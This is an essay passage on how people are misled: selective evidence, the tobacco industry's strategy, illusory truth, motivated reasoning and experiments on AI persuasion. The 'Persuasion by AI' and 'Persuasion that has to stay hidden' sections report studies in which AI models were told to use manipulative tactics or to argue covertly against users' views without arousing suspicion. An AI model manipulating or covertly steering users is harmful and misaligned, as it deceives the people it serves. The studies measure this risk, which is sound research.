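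Unravelling also requires that showing the evidence takes little money or effort, and that the audience knows which way the sender is biased and thinks about what is missing. An article on voluntary disclosure on the economics site VoxEU urges policymakers to help customers interpret silence, which would be unnecessary if customers always did so themselves.

Unravelling can still happen when the search is secret. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who investigates in secret and has limited scope to misreport the findings. When each side responds as well as it can to the other, the audience is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered, but it can't learn what the sender chose not to investigate.

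Often the audience doesn't know what to ask for. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace has a lower lifetime cost, including fuel. A customer might check every figure on the chart without wondering which other comparisons the salesman could have made.

### The tobacco industry's use of real studies

Gaps are especially hard to notice in a large scientific literature. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a strategy that the American tobacco industry adopted in the 1950s. The paper takes the history mainly from *Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

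In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, which had the largest circulation of any publication in the world, reported growing evidence that smoking causes cancer. The next year, doctors showed that mice developed malignant tumours after being painted with cigarette tar. The heads of six tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, and in December 1953 they agreed to respond with science of their own. They set up a research committee whose main activity was finding, funding and promoting studies that cast doubt on the link. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised the favourable research. The industry's internal research had already linked smoking to health risks.

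Even sound studies could help the tobacco industry. The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. The finding was important, and it also gave the industry something else to blame for the disease.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* models scientists comparing two treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Those who favour B test it, and all the scientists use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. Policymakers run no tests. They start out doubtful about B and learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on real results, but only those in which B did badly.

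Without the propagandist, the policymakers come to agree with the scientists after a slight lag. When the propagandist is added, in many settings every scientist becomes more than 99% sure that B is better, while the policymakers become nearly certain that it is worse.

Suppose B works 55% of the time and 20 scientists each try it on ten patients per round. By chance, B fails more often than it works in about 26% of these studies, so the propagandist has about five to pass on each round. In a typical one, B works for only three or four of the ten patients. That is fairly strong evidence against B, while the average study is only weak evidence for it, so it takes about three average studies to cancel out one of the propagandist's. On average, a policymaker who hears from fewer than 16 of the 20 scientists will therefore move towards the false belief.

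Part of the effect comes from counting the same study twice, once when a scientist reports it and again when the propagandist does. A policymaker who ignored the repeats would need to hear from only nine scientists. Weatherall and colleagues also ran their simulations without double counting and found that the propagandist was weaker but the overall results were similar.

Larger studies help much more. With 100 patients in each, about 13% of studies point the wrong way, and hearing from two scientists is enough. With 1,000 patients, fewer than one study in a thousand points the wrong way. For the same total number of patients, a few large studies give the propagandist fewer misleading results to share than many small ones. But adding scientists who do small studies can make things worse, because the propagandist gets more misleading results to share while each policymaker still has time to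 hear from only a few scientists. A long scientific debate can also help the propagandist, even when it helps the scientists avoid settling on the wrong answer too early.

The propagandist can also pay for new research and publish only the convenient results. A propagandist who can afford 1,000 patients does best to run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which B failed, because a single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour B. Yet Weatherall and colleagues found that sharing other people's studies often works better than producing new ones, especially when many scientists are working on a hard question. Sharing is also cheaper, and the studies don't carry an industry's name.

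Another tactic is to fund scientists whose methods already tend to give the desired answer. Weatherall and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which industry funded studies that measured whether heart drugs reduced irregular heartbeats. The drugs did, so they looked very successful. Later, studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs substantially increased them.

Even someone with no agenda can mislead people by selecting evidence. Another version of the model replaces the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side every round. The policymakers still move towards the truth, because the results in favour of B are stronger on average, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasting rules required balanced coverage of controversial topics, and Oreskes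 and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used those rules to get its preferred science on air.

The policymakers whom Weatherall and colleagues describe as rational are rational only in a limited sense. They respond correctly to each result but treat the propagandist's selection as a random sample, much as the judge took one test out of five for the only one. A policymaker who understood the selection could learn the truth from the propagandist alone by counting the reported results. About five of the 20 studies each round will go against B if it works 55% of the time, and about ten will if it works only 45% of the time.

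Real policymakers rarely know how many studies there are or how a source selects them. Weatherall and colleagues suggest hearing from more scientists and allowing for the possibility that the evidence has been filtered. But they warn that some rules for handling unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided, even though the rules look reasonable.

The model shows that selected evidence could have been enough to mislead people who didn't account for how the studies were chosen. It can't prove that the strategy delayed action on smoking, because there were other possible causes. Smoking was part of the culture, including among doctors and legislators, and the industry gave politicians a lot of money.

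### Persuading people with a better story

A persuader can offer an explanation of the evidence without changing the evidence itself. In 1920, when American prices were rising, Senator Arthur Capper blamed profiteers and urged people to boycott overpriced goods. He gave consumers an explanation for prices they could already see, and their resulting behaviour may have contributed to the recession of 1920–21.

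Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, assume that people adopt whichever explanation best fits the data they have. An explanation's fit is how probable those data are under that explanation and people's prior beliefs.

Suppose a fund does worse than the market for three years and then beats it for three. An investor starts out thinking the manager is equally likely to be good or poor. A good manager beats the market in 60% of years and a poor one in 40%. The three wins and three losses cancel out, so she should still think there is a 50% chance that he is good.

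The manager tells her that he spent the first three years learning the job, so those years don't show how good he is now. This exact record had a probability of 1.4% under her original explanation and has a probability of 2.0% under his. She adopts his because it fits the record better. She now counts only the three wins, and becomes 77% sure that he is good.

She hasn't asked how plausible the story was before she saw the record. If she thought only one manager in ten changes that completely, the story would have about a 14% chance of being true, and her confidence should rise only to 54%. The manager also saw the record before he chose his story. He could have told a different story if the record had been different, so the good fit is partly a result of the optimizer's curse.

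But a better fit also limits how far a story can move people. By Bayes' rule, their belief in a claim can't rise above:

prior belief ÷ fit

If someone starts out 10% sure of a claim, a story under which the data had a 50% chance of appearing can raise their confidence to 20% at most. A story under which the data were certain to appear can't change their confidence at all, because the data would have appeared whether the claim was true or false.

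This is why Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition between persuaders tends to neutralise the data. A rival might tell the investor that funds like this go in and out of fashion, so three bad years and then three good ones were inevitable. This story fits the record perfectly, so she adopts it and goes back to 50%, which happens to be the right answer here. But a rival could just as easily explain away six good years in a row, which should have made her 92% sure that the manager is good.

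Hearing the true explanation may not protect a careful reasoner either. When luck plays a large part, the true explanation gives any particular record a low probability, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that people often find a wrong explanation more convincing because it fits the record better. A persuader with several audiences also does better by telling each a different story in private.

In an online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion into two parts. The first is what people gain by replacing their original explanation with the true one, and the second is what they gain or lose by accepting the persuader's explanation instead of the true one. The investor already had the true explanation, so the manager's story could affect her only through the second part.

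Later experiments support the basic idea. People changed their beliefs when others offered explanations of data they could see for themselves, and explanations that fitted the data better were more persuasive.

The investor would be harder to mislead if the manager had to give his story in advance. In *The perils of a coherent narrative*, Ispano (2023) studies a persuader who explains how to interpret news before it arrives. The audience accepts the explanation only if it correctly predicts how often each kind of news occurs. The investor could apply a similar test by checking how often funds have three bad years followed by three good ones, though she would need records from a great many funds to tell 1.4% from 2.0%.

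### Can free evidence do harm?

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct given the evidence behind them. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1954 proof by L. J. Savage.

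Good proved that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The proof needs several premises:

1. The observation is free, so it costs no money, time or opportunities.
2. Making the observation doesn't change how well any of the options would turn out.
3. The agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value.
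4. The possible results don't overlap, one of them must occur, and the agent will learn exactly which one.
5. The agent will update by Bayes' rule on that result, and knows this in advance.

Whatever the result, the agent can still choose the option it would have chosen without looking. It will switch only if another option is better given that result. Looking is therefore at least as good as not looking for each possible result, and so it must be at least as good on average. In symbols:

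Σ P(E) × max V(A given E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × V(A given E)

E stands for the possible results, A for the options, and V for expected value. On the left, the agent picks the best option for each result, while on the right it has to pick one option for all of them.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge satisfies all of these premises, and the investigation doesn't hurt her. It doesn't help her either, because the prosecutor designed it so that she gets 70 verdicts right with or without it.

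The judge who sees one test out of five gets only 53 right, because she breaks the fifth premise. She updates on the test result itself instead of on the fact that the prosecutor found such a result to show her. The policymakers in the tobacco model make the same mistake. The investor breaks the premise in a different way, by letting the record decide which explanation she uses to interpret it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos on similar failures. Free evidence can do harm when people take signals at face value, forget things, think wishfully, cling to their beliefs or fail to imagine some of the possibilities.

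Ahmed and Salow argue that the fourth premise can fail even for someone with none of these faults. For example, someone might glance at a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and narrow the hand's position down to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the viewer becomes 67% confident that the number is even, pays 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is, and loses. If the hand is at an even position, the viewer will bet on odd and lose again. Someone who knows all this beforehand would do better not to look.

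The viewer can't work out that the true position is the middle one, because they can't tell exactly which three positions the glance has left open. Some philosophers deny that people can be unsure of their own evidence in this way. The example also fails if a glance makes the viewer confident enough of the middle position. Ahmed and Salow reply that Good's theorem was supposed to be obvious, and that it isn't obvious if it depends on the details of how people see.

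*The Value of Biased Information* (Das, 2023) describes inquiries that are certain to raise a person's confidence. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a wall is red and 1% sure that it is white under a red light. The wall will look red either way, so looking at it provides no information. But if seeing it counts as evidence that the wall is red, even when the wall is white, they will become certain that it is red. They would then risk $1,000 to win $1 on the wall being red, a bet they would have refused before looking because they would have expected to lose about $9. Das shows that requiring evidence to be true solves the problem here, but not in a more complicated case where the person looks at the wall and smells it.

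The other premises have exceptions too. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post on the proof, gives the example of a reader who learns who the villain is before choosing whether to read a crime novel. Learning this spoils the book, which breaks the second premise. The third premise rules out people who care about both the average of their possible outcomes and how much those outcomes vary. Ahmed and Salow point out that some decision theorists consider such preferences rational, and that people who have them may sometimes prefer not to know. Both exceptions can arise without a mistake in handling evidence.

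Ahmed and Salow propose the more reliable principle of making one's choice depend on the true answer to a question whenever this is free. A gambler could do this without looking at anything, by programming a computer to bet according to facts that only it can detect. Looking at evidence is useful when it makes the choice depend on the truth in the same way. For the judge who sees one test out of five, looking mostly makes the verdict depend on whether the prosecutor could find an incriminating result. She could correct for this if she knew how many tests he had run. If she knew only that prosecutors often fool her, she couldn't calculate the correction, but she could refuse to look at the result and get 70 verdicts right instead of 53.

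## How easily people take up bad ideas

Psychologists disagree about whether people are more often too gullible or too stubborn. Some think a persuader who understands how people think can lead them almost anywhere. Others think most people will keep their opinions whatever anyone tells them. That kind of stubbornness protects people from bad ideas but also stops them from learning, just as a judge who refuses to look at a prosecutor's evidence can't be misled by it but can't learn from an honest prosecutor either. Both groups of psychologists have good experiments, but the experiments measure quite different things.

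### Steering people's choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a computer program that learned to exploit the way people make choices. The researchers first trained a neural network on records of people playing a simple game normally, so that it could predict their next choices. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this simulated player until it could push the player towards a chosen behaviour, and finally tested the adversary on real people.

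In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward. Its goal was to make players prefer one of them, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so neither was better overall. The 157 players still picked the target square 70% of the time.

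In simulations, the adversary did this by rewarding the target square steadily until the player had settled on it. It then put rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so most of them went unseen. The faces always gave accurate feedback, but players saw a misleading selection of the rewards, like the judge who sees one test out of five.

In the second game, people had to press a key when a common symbol appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared, and received no information about how each player was doing. It placed more of them towards the end, when people tend to be less careful. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare symbols appeared at random.

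In the third game, which was about trust, a player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could hand any part of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible as the partner was generous at first, then sharply cut its repayments, and gave nothing back in the last round. It earned more than a partner that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version to equalize the two sides' earnings, and it narrowed the gap, so the same method can be used to make outcomes fairer.

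The stakes in these games were small, and nobody came away with a false belief about anything important. Players also had a good reason to choose a square they saw rewarded more often. The experiment shows that someone who controls what learners see, and has studied how they behave, can exploit a sensible way of learning. That knowledge has to be quite specific to the kind of learner. In simulations, the adversary trained on human choices got a standard learning algorithm to pick the target only 55% of the time, and the one trained on the algorithm got the simulated human to pick it 58% of the time.

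### Hearing the same thing twice

Repetition can persuade people even when the speaker knows little about them. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of trivia statements that few could check from memory. Later they rate the truth of statements in a second list, which mixes some from the first with new ones.

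In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They had reason to be suspicious of this literature, because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a statistically significant effect. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were missing, they estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was small and varied a lot between studies.

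Repeating a statement can make it seem truer for weeks. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw a set of statements. They found the effect each time, though it shrank as the delay grew. Overall, repeated statements got an average truth rating of 4.52, and new ones 4.14. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed some statements up to 27 times. Truth ratings kept rising with repetition, but the second encounter raised them most and later ones added less and less.

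In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a statement made participants rate it as truer, even when it contradicted what they knew. They compared two explanations. People might search their memory first and rely on how familiar a statement feels only if they find nothing, or they might rely on the feeling first and search their memory only if the feeling doesn't settle the matter. The second explanation fitted the data better, although *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has since re-examined it. Political commitment doesn't prevent the effect either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that people who accept climate science found sceptical claims more believable after hearing them again.

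But people can rate a statement as truer after seeing it repeated and still not believe it. Someone who reads twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean may still be confident that this is false, only slightly less so than before. Ye and colleagues note that repetition did not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

The most common explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber point out that ease and truth often do go together in daily life. This cue misleads people when someone repeats a claim to make it familiar. People can partly protect themselves by asking whether a claim is true when they first meet it. In earlier studies, a plain label saying that a claim was false also removed the effect of repetition, whereas a label saying that fact-checkers disputed the claim made little difference.

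### The case for stubbornness

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that people can't be very gullible, because communication wouldn't have survived if they were. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening did them more harm than good. Since people still listen to one another, they must have some way of filtering what they hear. On this account, they consider whether the speaker is competent and honest, and whether the message fits what they already believe. Even three-year-olds prefer to learn from someone who has been right before.

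The argument shows that listening must have benefited people on average in the conditions in which they evolved, but not that their filters work equally well against television advertising or a chatbot. Wei Dai's worry about instincts formed in a narrow range of situations applies to vigilance too.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, extended the case in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that propaganda and advertising mostly fail unless they tell people what they already wanted to hear, and that many false beliefs have little influence on what people do. In 2016, for instance, a rumour spread that powerful people were abusing children in a Washington pizzeria. Many Americans told pollsters they believed it, but very few acted as though real children were in danger, and some left the restaurant a bad review.

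One man did go there with a rifle and fire it. When a rumour reaches millions of people, a tiny share of them can do a lot of harm, so it isn't enough that nearly everyone acts sensibly. People can also vote based on beliefs they would never otherwise act on.

The best evidence that people are hard to persuade comes from elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments. Campaigns visited, phoned or wrote to randomly chosen voters, and researchers later asked both these voters and those who hadn't been contacted how they would vote or had voted. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Campaigns had some success when they contacted voters months before the election, but the effect had faded by election day. They could also persuade people if a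 candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to identify voters who might change their minds.

The same two researchers reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced voters' prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. So people who seem immovable on one question may be open to persuasion on another. Voters may be harder to persuade in a general election because most already know which party they prefer, and they hear from both sides.

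A campaign's failure to change people's minds doesn't prove that they are good judges. A voter who throws away every leaflet has a high threshold for being persuaded, but the campaign experiments don't measure whether that voter can tell good arguments from bad ones.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) measured both by combining studies of almost 200,000 people in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news. They were also better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones, which suggests that their threshold was, if anything, too high. This supports Mercier's side, at least for ordinary news. But the studies used stories that fact-checkers or researchers had already identified as false, and a falsehood carefully tuned to its audience may be much harder to spot.

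### Persuasion by AI

Language models can hold thousands of conversations at once, so researchers can measure persuasion on a much larger scale. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

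Ordinary members of the public moved people by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers who talk to the public by 6.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition by 8.3. The debaters had chosen their own topics and been paid to research them for about eight hours. The AI moved people by about 13 points. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they were still about 4 points behind it.

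The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed people's minds more.

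Changing one's mind after hearing a lot of relevant facts is not gullible. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. Earlier experiments led by Hackenburg, on almost 77,000 people, found that methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Even if every claim had been true, people would have had to allow for the AI choosing only claims that supported one side.

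In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. But most of the change in opinion from the political conversations didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

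*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested whether manipulative tactics make an AI more persuasive. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some then talked to an AI that tried to sway them towards one side. In one version, the AI was told to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. In another, it was given the same goal without these tactics, and told not to deceive. The other participants read cards that also favoured one side.

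The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side changed sides.

| Topic | Read one-sided cards | Talked to an AI given only a goal | Talked to an AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In conversations about public policy, the AI used at least one manipulative tactic in 30% of its replies when told to and 9% when not, but the difference in results was too small to rule out chance. People were less likely to change their minds when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed some group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. The AI may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade.

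The investment figures were high partly because people had little information about the funds. Akbulut and colleagues had invented both, so nobody had earlier experience of them, and switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. The results also differed between countries. For example, participants in India were more willing than the others to sign a petition or give up money in the policy experiments, even though their existing opinions strengthened less.

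### Persuasion that has to stay hidden

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged for people to discuss the chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an AI has to wait for the subject to come up. They built a chatbot with the usual features, which 3,160 people used for 12 weeks. For the last eight weeks, some of them used a version instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Some of the people who had used the normal version then had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

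The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have moved the vote by an estimated 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by 1, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

After five weeks, only a third of the people the hidden campaign targeted had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, but 40% still never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people the arguments reached was about 0.068, twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. So limited reach explains only part of the gap. The arguments were also weaker, since a typical mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the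 open conversation.

Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while people in the hidden campaign might have last read about basic income weeks before. The hidden campaign's estimated effect was twice as large, at 0.14, among people who had given the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey. Given how much the effects faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the open conversation's lead would probably have shrunk over time.

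People targeted by the hidden campaign were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would be easier to catch. The experiment tested only one issue and one deliberately restrained set of instructions, so a more determined company might have a larger effect.

These results largely reconcile the AI experiments with the campaign studies. People can be quite easy to persuade if they spend fifteen minutes with a well-informed advocate and hear nothing from the other side. They usually don't do this, and lack of interest protects their opinions more than good judgement does.

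### Ideas that spread without a persuader

Lack of interest protects people less from ideas they enjoy passing on. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that ideas evolve somewhat like genes. He used the word *meme* for an idea or practice that people learn or copy from one another, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a fashion. According to Dawkins, a meme does well if it lasts a long time and people copy it often and accurately.

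An idea doesn't have to be true to spread. Dawkins suggested that belief in hell survives because it frightens people into keeping and teaching it, whether or not hell exists. Truth does help when people can quickly see an idea's results. A bread recipe will soon disappear if the bread doesn't rise. But few people can test a story about a distant politician or the afterlife, and such stories can spread because they are frightening, funny or flattering.

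This can happen even if everyone is fairly good at telling truth from falsehood. Suppose a true story and a false one each start with one believer. Half of the people who hear the true story believe it, but only a quarter believe the false one. The true story is dull, so each believer tells 2.2 people on average, while each believer of the false story tells 5.2. The average number of new believers is:

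new believers per believer = people told × share who believe it

Suppose each new believer of a true story convinces 1.1 other people on average, and each new believer of a false story convinces 1.3. If both stories start with one believer, the true story gains about 7 new believers in the 20th round of telling, and the false one gains about 190. The false story spreads faster even though each listener is twice as likely to believe the true one, because believers of the false story tell more than twice as many people.

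*The spread of true and false news online* (Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter that fact-checkers had judged true or false. The false stories reached more people and spread faster. They were also more novel, which may be why people shared them. But sharing a story doesn't prove that someone believes it, and the stories fact-checkers investigate aren't typical of news in general.

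Sperber's more basic objection to memes is that people mostly don't copy ideas. He asks readers to imagine a chain of people, each of whom briefly sees a drawing and tries to reproduce it for the next. A meaningless scribble will soon change beyond recognition, but a five-pointed star will survive because people recognise it and draw a star from their own knowledge, correcting any wobbles in the version they saw. Most of the information in the new star comes from the person drawing it, not the previous drawing. Sperber thinks culture generally works like this. Listeners take a few cues from what someone says and rebuild the idea using what they already know and find natural.

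Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied in 2002 that ideas can evolve without exact copying. Even if each person changes an idea a little, some ideas can become more common because people prefer them or learn them from people they admire. This seems right, but Sperber's point still matters when looking for the source of a bad idea. If people rebuild ideas, someone who has heard only a harmless story can produce the first misleading version of it.

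Bloodletting shows both processes. In *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting* (2015), Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier note that many unrelated cultures have drawn blood to treat illness, so the prestige of Western doctors can't fully explain the practice. They had Americans pass stories along a chain, each person retelling what the last had written. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other treatments, as Dawkins would expect. In another experiment, a story about someone who was accidentally cut could turn into one about bloodletting, as Sperber would expect. The practice seems to appeal to a widespread intuition that illness is something bad inside the body that has to be let out.

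If a mistaken idea comes from an intuition, it can keep coming back after people have abandoned it, because they still have the intuition. Agreement between distant societies is also weaker evidence for an idea than it seems, because they may share the intuition that produced it.

### The flood that never came

A bad idea does less damage if people drop it when it fails. For decades, the best-known evidence that they don't was *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and said she received messages from beings on other planets. According to the messages, a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954, and a flying saucer would rescue her followers first. The researchers and their assistants joined the group, pretending to be believers.

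Neither the saucer nor the flood came. According to the book, Martin then announced that the group's faith had saved the world, and followers who had avoided publicity began calling newspapers and looking for converts. Festinger and his co-authors explained this as a way of reducing the discomfort of having been wrong. The followers couldn't undo the failure or their decision to give up jobs and possessions, but they could feel better if more people came to agree with them.

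*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) disputes nearly all of this, drawing on newly opened papers from Festinger's archive. Kelly found that the group had been looking for converts well before the prophecy failed. Afterwards, Martin took back the prediction, the recruiting stopped, and the group soon broke up. The researchers had also interfered with the group they were studying. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had helped cause the events of that night, and members of the team made up psychic messages. Kelly concludes that the researchers knew their main claims were false.

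If Kelly is right, the case is now evidence against the view it made famous. Martin's followers had accepted an absurd prediction and made sacrifices for it, but most of them gave it up when it plainly failed. Few ideas can be tested as clearly as a flood predicted for a particular date, however, and people can keep believing a prediction of moral decline despite almost any evidence. Other groups have kept going even after a failed date. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in October 1844. When that didn't happen, many of them left, but some decided that the date had marked an event in heaven and went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

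Psychologists taught the version of events in *When Prophecy Fails* for nearly seventy years. The story was memorable and fitted an attractive theory, and readers had little reason to doubt three respected researchers who had been present. The evidence that could have corrected their readers was in Festinger's private papers.

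## How people persuade themselves

People can go wrong even when they have the evidence they need, because they use only the part that suits them. *Motivated reasoning* is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach.

A man falls in love with a cottage ninety minutes from his office. He asks himself whether he could live with the commute, and remembers a long train ride on which he happily read a novel. He also thinks of a colleague who travels just as far and never complains. That seems like enough, so he stops there. Then his sister sends him an article about how miserable commuters are. He reads it closely and notices that the survey was small and that most of the people in it drove, so he dismisses it. He now has two reasons to think the commute will be fine and none to think otherwise, and it reassures him that all his evidence agrees.

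Each step was reasonable in itself, since everyone has to stop thinking at some point and the survey was small. But he would have kept thinking if he had first remembered a cancelled train, and he wouldn't have checked the survey's size if it had found commuters happy.

### What each step does to the evidence

Suppose there are nine pieces of evidence about a claim, and each points the right way 60% of the time. A woman who looks at all nine and goes with the majority will accept the claim 73% of the time if it is true and 27% of the time if it is false. Now suppose she wants it to be true, and stops looking as soon as more of the evidence is for it than against it, which may be after the first piece. She will accept it 88% of the time if it is true and 59% of the time if it is false.

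Stopping early doesn't distort the evidence she has seen. If she stops when she has seen one more piece of evidence for the claim than against it, Bayes' rule gives the claim a 60% probability, and such claims will be true 60% of the time. But she may later remember only that she looked into the question and the evidence favoured the claim. If she treats that as the result of a full search, she will be too confident, because she will think the claim is 73% likely.

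Examining unwelcome evidence more harshly does more damage. Suppose she looks at all nine pieces but finds an excuse to dismiss half of the unfavourable ones, whether or not they are sound. If the claim is false, on average 3.6 pieces will support it and 5.4 will count against it. She throws out half of the 5.4, leaving 2.7, so the false claim seems to have more evidence for it than against it. She could correct for this if she knew how much she had thrown out. But she had a specific reason for each dismissal, and she never looked for similar faults in the evidence she liked.

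She may then treat her remaining reasons as independent evidence, although she selected them, much as the prosecutor picked one test out of five. Here, though, the person who selected the evidence also judges it, and she may not realise how much she left out.

### A case one can believe

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people's wishes affect their beliefs mainly by changing what they remember and which rules of reasoning they apply. Someone who wants a particular answer searches for facts and principles that support it. They don't notice that the search is one-sided, so they feel objective.

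In one set of experiments, Kunda and her colleagues led some people to value introversion and others to value extraversion. The first group recalled more times they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. They also came to see themselves as somewhat more introverted.

But they couldn't believe whatever they liked. Extraverts who had just learned to value introversion still described themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did. Kunda concluded that people need a justification for what they want to believe that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they will accept an unwelcome conclusion if they can't find such a justification.

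In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. After reading the result of a single study, people on both sides moved towards its conclusion. They then read criticisms of the research and replies to those criticisms. After that, they found the study that contradicted their view much less convincing than the other one, and the two sides ended up further apart than they had started. So people used the extra information to reject what they had at first accepted.

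In the 1970s many psychologists thought wishes had little to do with results like these. A supporter of the death penalty who has read a lot of evidence that it works has some reason to suspect a study that finds otherwise, whatever they want to be true. Kunda accepted that prior beliefs could explain some of the experiments, and tried to rule out that explanation in one of her own. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but there was no such difference among men, who had presumably heard the same things about coffee. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the risk as mild.

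A wish may affect only which question a person asks. Kunda suggested that someone who would like to be outgoing asks "Am I outgoing?" and then looks for examples that fit, as people normally do when they consider a question. In one study, people who were asked whether they were extraverted remembered more extraverted behaviour than people who were asked whether they were introverted. If the man with the cottage had asked himself whether he would come to hate the journey, he might have remembered different train trips.

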